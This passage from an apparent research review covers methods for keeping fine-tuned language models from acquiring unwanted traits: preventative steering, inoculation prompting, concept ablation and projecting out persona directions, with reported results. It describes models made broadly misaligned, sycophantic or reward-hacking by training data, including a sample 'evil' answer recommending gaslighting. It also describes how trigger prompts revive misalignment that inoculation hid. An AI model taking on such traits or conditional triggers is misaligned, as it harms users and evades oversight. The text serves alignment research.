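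The most practical test comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They extracted an honesty direction from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by training a classifier on its honest and dishonest answers in 50 scenarios. They then applied the direction to a version of the model misaligned by training on risky financial data, which had lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. For each token, their steering method raises the projection on the honesty direction to a target value if it is too low. Steering raised the misaligned model's score to 79.4% and the original model's to 81.2%, so the direction worked about as well after the harmful training as before it.

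Herbster and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment "does not rotate the honesty direction", but their experiment doesn't establish this. The early OLMo directions showed that a direction can rotate a long way and still be useful for steering. Settling the question would require extracting a new honesty direction from the misaligned model and comparing it with the original.

The distinction matters because prediction is less forgiving than steering. Let $v$ be the old direction and $v'$ the new one, both of length 1, with cosine $c$. Adding $\epsilon v$ to an activation raises its projection on $v'$ by $c\epsilon$. If $c$ is 0.3, someone steering the model can make up the loss by pushing about three times as hard, at some risk to coherence. Now suppose that fine-tuning has shifted the activations by $d$, and someone reads the shift with the old direction:

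$$\langle v, d\rangle = c\,\langle v', d\rangle + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\langle n, d\rangle$$

Here $n$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $v'$. With $c = 0.3$, the trait has a weight of 0.3 and the unrelated movement along $n$ has a weight of 0.95. Multiplying the result by three scales both terms equally, so it doesn't remove the error. At $c = 0.9$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.44, which is much better, but a large shared drift could still dominate a small change in the trait.

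## Adding a trait direction during training

Measurements like these can show that a shift along a trait direction accompanies a change in behaviour, but not that the direction helps cause the change. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the direction during training. The best-studied method is preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction only while the model trains. It is meant to protect the model from bad training data, but measurements taken before fine-tuning can also help predict which traits a given direction will protect against.

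### The procedure

Grant and colleagues use the simplest version, with one vector at one layer:

1. Extract the trait direction $v$ from the original model and keep it fixed.
2. Choose a layer $\ell$ and a strength $\epsilon$.
3. During training, add $\epsilon v$ to that layer's output at every token. Compute the loss from the altered activations and update the weights as usual.
4. After training, remove the vector.

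In most of their experiments, they steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the 20th of its 28 blocks, with $\epsilon = 2$. They trained LoRA adapters for three passes through 4,681 "evil" answers. For example, when a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, the answer recommends gaslighting the person and isolating them from other views.

### Why pushing towards a trait can protect against it

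Adding an evil vector during fine-tuning can keep a model from becoming evil, because fine-tuning changes the weights in response to differences between the model's predictions and the training text. If the vector already makes evil answers likely, the weights need to change less to produce them. Removing the vector after training then removes its contribution.

Suppose that fitting the data requires a projection of 4 on the trait direction, the model's projection starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the current projection and 4. Training then changes the weights until the projection reaches 4.

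| Strength of the vector | Loss before training | Projection after training, without the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 |
| 10 | 18 | −6 |

At a strength of 2, the vector supplies half of the trait, so the weights learn only the other half. At 6, the vector overshoots, so training moves the weights away from the trait and the model ends with less of it than it started with. At 10, the loss starts higher than it would without the vector, and the final projection is the lowest in the table.

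Bhalla and colleagues express a similar idea in terms of probabilities and call it "explaining away" a concept. They consider training that maximises a reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The best model is then

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A reward usually combines several concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty. If these are statistically independent, and $c_i(x,y)$ is a classifier's score for concept $i$, the formula becomes

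$$\log \pi_*(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K$ depends only on the prompt. Now suppose that one of the concepts is flattery, which the developer doesn't want. Steering towards flattery during training raises the log-probability of flattering answers, ideally by exactly the flattery term in the sum. The weights then need to supply only the other terms.

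A real vector won't match the unwanted term exactly. If a flattery vector also makes answers warmer, the model will learn less warmth from the data, including warmth the developer wanted. Explaining away therefore implies that preventative steering should also reduce how much the model learns of anything else the vector promotes.

To test the approach, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, including overconfidence, formality and a habit of bringing up goblins, by rewriting the answers to 5% of the prompts in the supervised data and creating new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in the DPO data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of test prompts. Steering towards a trait during DPO substantially reduced it, as did using a prompt that asks for the trait or subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. Deleting individual tokens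 was less reliable for the broad traits, presumably because they aren't tied to particular words.

### How well it protects against "evil"

In tests by Grant and colleagues, the original Qwen model scored 0 out of 100 for evil. Training on the evil answers raised the score to 91.7, but only to 33.3 when they added the evil vector during training. On a milder dataset, the scores were 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it.

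The protected model's answers varied widely around its average evil score of 33.3. About 30% scored 50 or more, and its ten answers to one question about conflicts between groups ranged from 0 to 90.

Any added vector might protect a model in this way, whatever its direction, if the model learned to be evil only when the vector was present. To test this, Grant and colleagues also trained models with their two control vectors, one random and one for sycophancy. These models kept 98% and 95% of the evil score they would have had without steering, so the direction matters.

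The steered model scored 33.3 when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 4.8 with Qwen's default system prompt. The same change lowered the score of the model trained without steering by only 6.7 points. Much of the evil that steering failed to prevent was therefore tied to the training context.

Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took the model that had reached 91.7 and trained it further on the same evil data. It ended up 61 points less evil with steering than without. At every steering strength they tested on both this model and the original, the reductions relative to unsteered training differed by at most 2.8 points. This fits the simple model above, in which the end point depends on the data and the vector but not on the starting weights.

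### The gradient along the trait direction

The simple model predicts that a strong enough vector reverses the direction of learning. Grant and colleagues checked this by measuring the gradient at the steered layer:

$$\bar C = \operatorname{mean}_t \cos\!\left(-\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal L,\; v\right)$$

A positive $\bar C$ means that training would amplify the trait, and a negative $\bar C$ means that training would weaken it. Before training, $\bar C$ on the evil data was +0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the evil vector added. Adding a random vector produced a negative gradient along that vector's own direction, but it didn't reverse the gradient along the evil direction.

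These cosines are about as small as those expected between random directions, and they are meaningful only because they are averaged over many tokens and 200 sequences. Nearly all of the gradient points in other directions, so it is unclear whether this small component matters.

To find out, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly, rather than adding a vector to the activations. At every layer and token, they either removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction or forced that part to point towards or away from the trait. The table gives the evil scores after one pass through the data, so they aren't comparable with the three-pass scores above.

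| Training | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from the trait | Forced towards the trait | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil data | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil data with preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Harmless data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

Forcing the gradient away from the trait direction almost completely prevented the model from becoming evil, and forcing it towards that direction made the model evil even when it was trained on harmless data. The same changes along a random direction had no real effect. This is good causal evidence that the trait direction matters during training.

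But removing the component only lowered the score from 90.0 to 89.6. The model learned to be evil about as well when its activations received no direct training signal along the evil direction. It probably did so through other directions. It may also have moved along the evil direction indirectly, since an activation's change can differ from its gradient. Under preventative steering, removing the component weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the reversed gradient explains only part of the protection.

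The forced gradients are also much cruder than those in normal training. Forcing the gradient toward evil while training on the evil data lowered answer coherence from 89 to 31 out of 100. Forcing the gradient away from the trait for three passes instead of one moved the average projection on the evil direction from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model produced nonsense. Ordinary preventative steering is more stable because its push weakens as the weights adjust. With the vector present, the gradient cosine moved toward zero, from −0.0226 at the start of training to −0.0040 at the end.

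The finished models' projections on the evil direction did not reliably predict how evil they were. Grant and colleagues ran each model on the evil training text, without a vector or an added prompt, and compared its average projection with the original model's. The model trained without protection had moved 5.7 units towards evil. The steered model had moved 7.0 units away from it, yet it scored 33.3 for evil, while the original scored 0. Ranking the three models by projection would have wrongly made the steered one the least evil. The simple model predicts a shift away from evil for a strong vector, but it doesn't predict the evil behaviour, so the evil the steered model learned must depend on something other than its average position along this direction.

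### Why the loss can rise while the defence works

At the strength used in the main experiments, adding the evil vector made the evil training answers harder to predict. Before training, the average loss on these answers was 3.703 without a vector and 3.968 with the evil vector. A random vector of the same length raised it about as much, to 3.938. If the evil vector simply explained the evil in the data, adding it should have lowered the loss.

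The evil vector did lower the loss at strengths up to 1, with the minimum at 0.75. Because the same vector enters at every token, the chain rule connects the loss to the gradient along the vector:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal L,\; v\rangle$$

At the vector strength that minimizes the loss, the total gradient along $v$ is zero. Beyond that point, a stronger vector raises the loss, and training pushes activations back along $-v$. The measured $\bar C$ changed sign between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, close to the minimum. The rising loss and the gradient that weakens the trait therefore both result from making the vector too strong. The last row of the earlier table gives a small example of this.

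The simple model predicts that fine-tuning teaches none of the trait when the vector's strength is at the minimum of the loss, because nothing remains to be learned along that direction. But the evil score was still 63.3 at a strength of 1, and lowering it to 2.8 took a strength of 9. The vector therefore has to reverse the push along the trait direction, not just stop it, which agrees with the experiment that removed the gradient component.

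### Predicting protection across traits

In the test most relevant to forecasting, Grant and colleagues asked whether an evil vector would protect a model from learning sycophancy, and whether a sycophancy vector would protect it from learning evil. Before training, they measured how each vector changed the gradient along the other trait's direction.

With the evil vector added at a strength of 5, sycophantic data produced a negative gradient along the sycophancy direction, with a cosine of −0.037 or lower at some layers. With the sycophancy vector added at the same strength, evil data still produced a positive gradient along the evil direction at layer 20, with a cosine of 0.007. Before training the models, the researchers therefore predicted that the evil vector would protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

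| Vector added during training | Strength | Evil score after evil data | Sycophancy score after sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Evil | 1.5 | 44.5 | 80.6 |
| Evil | 5 | – | 59.2 |
| Sycophancy | 1.5 | 87.1 | 56.2 |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 81.4 | – |

Both predictions held. At a strength of 5, adding the evil vector lowered sycophancy by 35 points, while adding the sycophancy vector lowered evil by only 10. The two vectors have similar lengths, so the gap isn't explained by one addition being larger than the other. The cosine between the vectors couldn't have predicted the gap either, because cosines are symmetric. The gradient measurement can be asymmetric because it also depends on the data and on how the later layers process the altered activations.

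This is a real forecast, made from the untrained model, of how an intervention on one trait affects another, but it covers only two traits in one model. The asymmetry is partial, since the sycophancy vector gave some protection against evil. A random vector at a strength of 5 on the sycophantic data would have been a useful control, because so strong a push might interfere with learning in general. The forecast also concerns protection by a vector, not spillover from ordinary fine-tuning.

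### Where the gradient test fails

Grant and colleagues repeated the measurement for seven traits in the same model. The strength was 2 for every trait except hallucination, where it was 9.

| Trait | Gradient cosine without steering | Gradient cosine with steering | Trait score without steering | Trait score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.0122 | −0.0214 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
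| Hallucination | +0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Pirate speech | +0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | +0.0011 | +0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Capital letters | +0.0055 | −0.0238 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | +0.0062 | −0.0331 | 88.7 | 67.5 |

The prediction fails worst for hallucination. The hallucination vector reversed the gradient more strongly than the evil vector did, but the model learned to make things up almost as readily as it did without the vector. The error for Spanish was the opposite. At a strength of 2, the vector barely changed the gradient but protected the model completely. This mismatch depends on the exact strength, because the cosine is clearly negative at both 1.5 and 3, but someone who tested only 2 would have wrongly concluded that the vector offered little protection.

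The test worked better on Qwen3-4B, a model that Grant and colleagues had not used to develop it. The gradient along the pirate direction changed from amplifying to attenuating, and steering cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5. For hallucination, the gradient was already attenuating before they added the vector, and steering failed, with scores of 99.2 and 98.5. They argue that the test predicted this failure correctly, because the vector had no amplifying signal to reverse. But the same rule would have wrongly predicted failure for sycophancy in the larger model.

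The column without steering also applies to ordinary fine-tuning. It measures the same thing as the gradient score that Kowal and colleagues reached on the way to projection difference, except that it uses a cosine instead of a dot product. For sycophancy it has the wrong sign. The sycophantic data pushed activations slightly away from the sycophancy direction at the first step, yet training on those data raised the trait from 1.6 to 94.2. On Qwen3-4B, the gradient along the hallucination direction had a cosine of −0.14, computed slightly differently, and training still raised hallucination to 99.2. A forecaster who relied on this number alone would have judged both datasets safe.

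A larger reversal doesn't mean a better defence in every model either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil vector changed the cosine by −0.068 and left an evil score of 55.8. A prompt changed the cosine by only −0.0098 and left a score of 0.9.

The test also requires a good trait direction, which can be hard to get from a model that refuses to express the trait. Qwen3-4B refused all 1,000 requests to produce evil answers, so the direction that Grant and colleagues first extracted separated refusals from normal answers and gave no protection. They had to build a new one by running Qwen3-4B on another model's evil text.

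### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a prompt. During training, developers add a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they leave it out afterwards. In Bhalla and colleagues' terms, the prompt explains away the unwanted concept by making it more likely. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% when a production model was trained with reinforcement learning.

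Explaining away fits prompts better than it fits vectors. Grant and colleagues found that evil prompts lowered the loss on the evil answers from 3.703 to 3.358, whereas neutral prompts raised it slightly. The evil prompts also changed the gradient less than vectors did, moving its cosine with the evil direction close to zero (0.0023) without reversing its sign. Removing the gradient's component along that direction entirely left the protection intact, with evil scores of 1.2 before and 1.1 after, so inoculation doesn't seem to depend on that component.

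The number of prompts makes a large difference. The evil score after training was 1.7 with a single fixed prompt, 31.6 with prompts drawn at random from a set of three, and 75.7 with a set of ten. The average gradient doesn't explain this, since in a related test on sycophancy, the gradients for sets of prompts fell within the range of those for single prompts. Grant and colleagues suspect the difference comes from consistency from one training step to the next, which a measurement at the first step can't detect.

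Inoculation also does much less for a trait the model already has. When the model that scored 91.7 was retrained on evil data, inoculation with three prompts lowered its score by 0.7 points compared with no defence, while steering lowered it by 61. A single fixed prompt helped a little more in a milder case, but still far less than steering.

A prompt and a steering vector derived from it can lead to similar behaviour by different routes, which is one more reason not to infer a mechanism from a single score. Grant and colleagues averaged the change in activations that the evil prompts cause at each layer and used these averages as steering vectors at all layers. The vectors protected the model, with an evil score of 13.0, but the gradients under them had a cosine of only 0.43 with those under the prompts, lower than the 0.67 for training with no defence.

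Riché and colleagues compared both methods with several others in nine setups, each with a trait to learn and a trait to avoid. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods. However, prompts work only if the model can follow them. Riché and colleagues tested this with a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and a base model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while preventative steering did well in two of the three.

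Their own method replaces the vector with a LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait, which they freeze during fine-tuning and then discard. It worked in all three cases. On average over the nine set-ups, it suppressed the unwanted trait more than steering did but kept less of the wanted one. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the ranking could change. A random adapter of the same size had no effect, and neither did random vectors.

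### Prompts that bring the trait back

A model can pass standard tests after inoculation and still have the trait. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation often eliminates misalignment in ordinary conversation but not when the prompt contains cues from training. Even with those cues, misalignment is less frequent than without inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes that fixed inoculation prompts can also make wanted traits depend on context. Its remedy is to train on the mixed data with the inoculation prompt and on a small set of clean examples without it.

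Internal geometry predicts well which prompts act as triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored.

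They then tried other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and computed its cosine with the average activation on the inoculated training examples. This cosine correlated with how much misalignment the prompt brought back, at 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion one. The correlations for a standard measure of similarity between the texts were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, which inoculated models against writing in capital letters, the correlations were about 0.9 for activations and slightly negative for text.

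These are strong results, but they rank prompts in an already fine-tuned model. Some of the prompts also ask for bad advice outright. Since some prompts probably bring out misalignment in any model, it would be useful to know how well each prompt's effect on the original model predicts the same ranking.

Preventative steering may have an advantage over inoculation prompting because it leaves no prompt to act as a trigger. In 2026, researchers compared the two methods on several fine-tuning tasks by restoring the inoculation prompt at test time. The steered models usually showed less of the unwanted trait than the inoculated ones, but one of the two tests of emergent misalignment showed no clear difference.

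### What else the model fails to learn

A defence is useful only if the model still learns what it should. Grant and colleagues tested this by converting every answer in the evil data to capital letters and measuring how much of this harmless style the model still learned with the defence in place.

| Defence | Evil score | Capital letters in answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
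| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Inoculation, ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

With either method, the settings that nearly eliminated evil also blocked most of the capital letters. The defence itself caused this side effect, and similarity between trait directions seems unlikely to predict it, because capital letters have no obvious connection with evil.

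The trade-off is sometimes better. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters while steering with the capitals vector at a strength of 1, the model stopped learning capitals but still learned Spanish. Inoculation prompts blocked both. But how selective a prompt is depends heavily on the training setup. With translated Spanish answers and a prompt that asked for Spanish, the model learned 35% of the capitals when the loss covered every token and 92% when it covered only the answers.

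Steering can also change how a model handles dangerous requests. Earlier tests found that preventative steering preserves scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that those tests didn't measure refusal. The team fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding a hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3, then tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

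Without steering, the models complied with 61 to 91% of the requests. At a steering strength of 3, compliance fell to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and 6.3% in Qwen2.5-14B, while hallucination, the trait the vector targeted, stayed at 70% or above. Most of the drop in compliance had happened by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks would not have detected this drop.

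The hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, and the vector counteracted this, possibly because a hallucination direction contrasts answering confidently with admitting ignorance, which may overlap with the contrast between complying and declining. Tang and colleagues didn't compare the vector with a refusal direction, so this is a guess. This case would be a good test of the gradient measurement, which requires only the original model and could be computed along a refusal direction before training.

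This side effect is welcome, but others may not be. Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects on refusal, and in every model the results of at least two of the three safety tests moved in opposite directions. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so changes of that size could be noise.

### New facts and harmless data

Teaching a model facts it doesn't know can make it more willing to state things it is unsure of, even when the training data contains no hallucinations. Researchers tested this in 2025 by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 recent events, each phrased in 20 ways. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more on unrelated questions.

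Adding a hallucination vector at all layers during training, at a strength of 1.25, returned hallucination to its original level of about 20 out of 100, and the model still got 79% of the new facts right. Subtracting the vector from the finished model, strongly enough to achieve the same reduction, lowered accuracy to 37%. Adding this kind of vector during training therefore worked well when the training answers were true, though it barely helped when every answer was a hallucination. The two experiments also steered at different layers, which may account for part of the difference. Still, a trait seems easier to block when it is a side effect of training than when the data teach it directly.

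The researchers also tried preventative steering on data that don't require it: sound medical answers and answers the model had written itself. Evil stayed near zero, but sycophancy and hallucination, which the original model shows to some extent, fell almost to zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

When the training data are the model's own answers, the projection difference is zero, so the forecast would be no change. But the vector adds sycophancy that the data don't contain, so training adjusts the weights to cancel it. The cancellation remains after the vector is removed, which causes the overshoot. Grant and colleagues saw the same effect with optimism, which fell from 77.7 in the original model to 67.5 after steered training on optimistic data. A forecast for a steered fine-tune therefore has to include the vector as well as the dataset.

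If this account were complete, subtracting a vector during training should make the model learn more of the trait. The 2026 comparison of steering and inoculation also tested this. Subtracting the "evil" vector did not raise misalignment in Qwen3-32B during training on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. It did raise misalignment in Mistral-Small-24B during training on examples of reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring. Neither result is strong evidence, because only 2.6% and 1.4% of answers were misaligned without steering, and the evaluation used just eight questions. Subtraction had clearer effects on sycophancy and on the choice of language, where the trait was easy to measure and the data taught it directly.

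## Removing a trait direction or steering against it during training

When a vector is subtracted during training, the model can compensate, because the weights can learn to write more along the same direction. Projection takes that option away. It deletes the direction from the activations at the chosen layers, so nothing written along it there reaches the layers above. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, each activation becomes

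$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

Projecting the direction (1, 0) out of the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4), whatever the first coordinate was. Subtracting 5 units of that direction instead gives (−2, 4), which does depend on the first coordinate. Projection also changes what the model can learn, because backpropagation applies the same projection matrix to the gradient, so earlier layers receive no training signal along the removed direction.

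The simple model used earlier for preventative steering, in which training has to raise the projection from 0 to 4, shows how the operations differ.

| Operation during training | Projection that later layers receive | Projection after training, without the operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Add 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 |

In the toy example, the loss never falls under projection. A real model has thousands of other directions, and the hope is that it will use them to learn the task without the trait.

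### Concept ablation fine-tuning

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, used projection to train models that write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. They began with an ordinary fine-tune and used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which it had moved the activations. They read the texts that lay furthest along each component and picked out the components that seemed to represent something undesirable, such as violence or illegal activity. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with those directions projected out, and tested it without the projection. In another version, they chose features from a sparse autoencoder instead. Neither version used any of the test questions.

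Removing directions chosen from principal components reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. The tenfold reduction often quoted for the method is a round figure, and Nadaf points out that no single experiment produced it. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than models trained with the method at the same level of code vulnerability, so the method doesn't work just by making the model learn less. Removing random directions, or simply the top-ranked ones, reduced misalignment less than removing the directions the researchers chose.

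They also tried the method on multiple-choice tasks where a misleading cue was right in every training example and wrong in every test example. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the correct pronoun in training always matched the gender stereotype for the profession. Removing the directions for the misleading cue raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on some tasks. The method failed when the model had to separate subject-verb agreement questions from pronoun questions, because they struggled to find features for one grammatical concept that didn't also involve the other. Traits with similar directions could cause the same difficulty.

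Concept ablation takes a lot of work because someone has to interpret the features of each new model, and nobody has tested it across a wide range of model families and sizes (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). According to Nadaf, adding 100 harmless examples to the training data achieves the same result, so ablation is mainly useful when the data can't be changed. A more basic problem for forecasting is that the version with principal components needs a model that has already undergone the harmful fine-tuning, so it can't predict that fine-tune's effects beforehand.

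### Removing a persona subspace found in advance

Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the contrast between reckless and cautious authors described earlier. For the interventions, Nadaf kept up to four directions at each of three middle layers. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | Same intervention with random directions |
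|---|---|---|---|
| Project out during training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Project out of a finished misaligned model | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Add the leading direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | – |

Projecting out the subspace during training eliminated misalignment in all three runs and made the answers slightly more coherent. It also worked on extreme-sports advice, where the misalignment rate fell from 25.9% to zero. The result was the same after Nadaf removed the subspace's overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, which suggests that the projection didn't work by disrupting that character.

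In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the control's four random directions contain on average about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, much less than the persona subspace contains. The control therefore does not rule out that deleting any four directions the model uses heavily would have a large effect. Nadaf acknowledges this and did not run a control that matched the amount of activation removed.

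A bigger concern is that the model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it was trained to give, which fell from 90.2% of answers to financial questions to zero. This is not fully independent evidence, because the judge used the same alignment scale for both measurements, and anything that makes every answer better aligned will lower both. Still, the projection may have removed the model's ability to take on a bad character at all. Nadaf didn't test this directly, but a related experiment, which stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by misaligned models, suggests that the risk is real. The restriction slightly reduced the preference for misaligned answers, but it also cut a measure of the model's ability to portray a capable bad author on request from 9.31 to 3.50. The same restriction on random directions left that measure at 9.56.

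Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned helped much less, cutting misalignment by 36% (confidence interval 17 to 52%). Either the trained model has other ways to express misalignment, or projection is less effective when applied this late. Editing the finished weights did no better. Nadaf deleted the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but injecting the persona direction still brought misalignment back as strongly as before the edit.

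### Injecting the direction and filtering the weight gradient

For the injection test, Nadaf added the leading persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning. The strength of the added direction was a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
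| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

The drop at 0.50 is misleading because fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent at that strength, and 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned. A random direction produced no misalignment at strengths up to 0.30. Together with the projection result, this is good evidence that the original model contains directions that can cause broad misalignment, and that training on bad financial advice acts through them.

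The last row of the earlier table seems to contradict this. Nadaf filtered each gradient so that the matrices writing to the residual stream couldn't change along the persona subspace, and misalignment was the same as without the filter. But the filter stops only direct writing along the subspace, leaving the indirect route through later layers open, while projecting the activations removes any movement along the subspace at the chosen layers, wherever it came from. The comparison isn't exact, because the filtered runs trained only two types of weight matrix and the projected runs trained seven.

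Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which kept only the part of the gradient along the subspace. Misalignment fell to 11.5%, and the trained behaviour fell from about 80% to 51%. Learning restricted to these directions can therefore produce some misalignment, but normal fine-tuning doesn't depend on them.

### Keeping the task without the misalignment

Other experiments have removed much of the misalignment while preserving the trained behavior. Drake and Eberstadt projected a single misalignment direction out of Qwen2.5-32B while training it on insecure code with LoRA. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, whereas removing a random direction only lowered it to 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when the random direction was removed. Each figure comes from one training run. This may have worked better than Nadaf's intervention because of the choice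 of task, since a model can write insecure code without becoming reckless in general, but giving reckless financial advice is itself reckless.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept bad advice while preventing most of the wider misalignment. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy misaligned by bad financial advice and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that had changed. They kept 20 features that passed two tests: steering with the feature had to misalign the original model, and steering against it had to make the misaligned copy behave better. During a new fine-tune, they penalised these features only for moving in the harmful direction:

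$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^0)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^0-z_k)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^0$ is its activity in the original model on the same text. Misalignment raises the activity of features in $K^+$ and lowers the activity of those in $K^-$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

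Penalising the features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on six other datasets, including bad legal advice and vulnerable code. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the trained behaviour fell by about 4%. Penalising random features did not help. For the same reduction in misalignment, the method preserved more of the trained behaviour on average than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did.

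With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Freezing the layers above the penalised one did not prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the newly misaligned model and found other features at the same layer that could control misalignment. Penalising these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower. *Persona Vectors* describes a similar failure, in which penalising movement along a trait direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions.

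Nadaf's projection held up better, with only 0.024% of answers misaligned after a second pass through the data. Deleting a direction may be harder to get around than a penalty, which only discourages movement along it. But Nadaf's model had also lost the trained behaviour, so it isn't clear that a model that kept that behaviour would stay protected for as long. Deletion can also be incomplete: *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that a concept in image classifiers could survive projection in a form that linear probes miss.

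### When steering away makes misalignment worse

The previous section's tests of subtraction were weak because so few answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt tested subtraction where misalignment was common, using full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Without steering, an average of 24.2% of answers were misaligned over three training runs. Subtracting the misalignment direction throughout training raised the average to 49.7%. In the first run, the rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at the weaker of two strengths and to 51.2% at the stronger. Subtracting random directions of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

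They propose that the model overcompensates. Fitting the bad medical answers requires some movement along the misalignment direction, and subtracting the vector increases the distance the weights have to cover. When the vector is removed after training, the extra movement remains, as in the row of the toy table that ends at 6. This is preventative steering with the sign reversed, and the result supports the cancellation account much better than the earlier tests did.

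Drake and Eberstadt also added the direction while training on code, which produced no more misalignment than adding a random direction. They conclude that adding a direction during training isn't enough to make a model broadly misaligned. But the cancellation account predicts the same result, since this is ordinary preventative steering. A more informative test would add the direction while training on the medical advice, where there is substantial misalignment to prevent.

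Nadaf argues that misalignment rose here but fell under projection because the operations differ, citing Drake and Eberstadt's use of projection on a model trained on the same kind of medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of a 32-billion-parameter model after training, which lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. Their experiment differs from the steering experiment in timing and model size as well as operation, so the comparison is less direct than Nadaf suggests. Comparing projection with subtraction of the same direction during training on the same medical data would isolate the effect of the operation.

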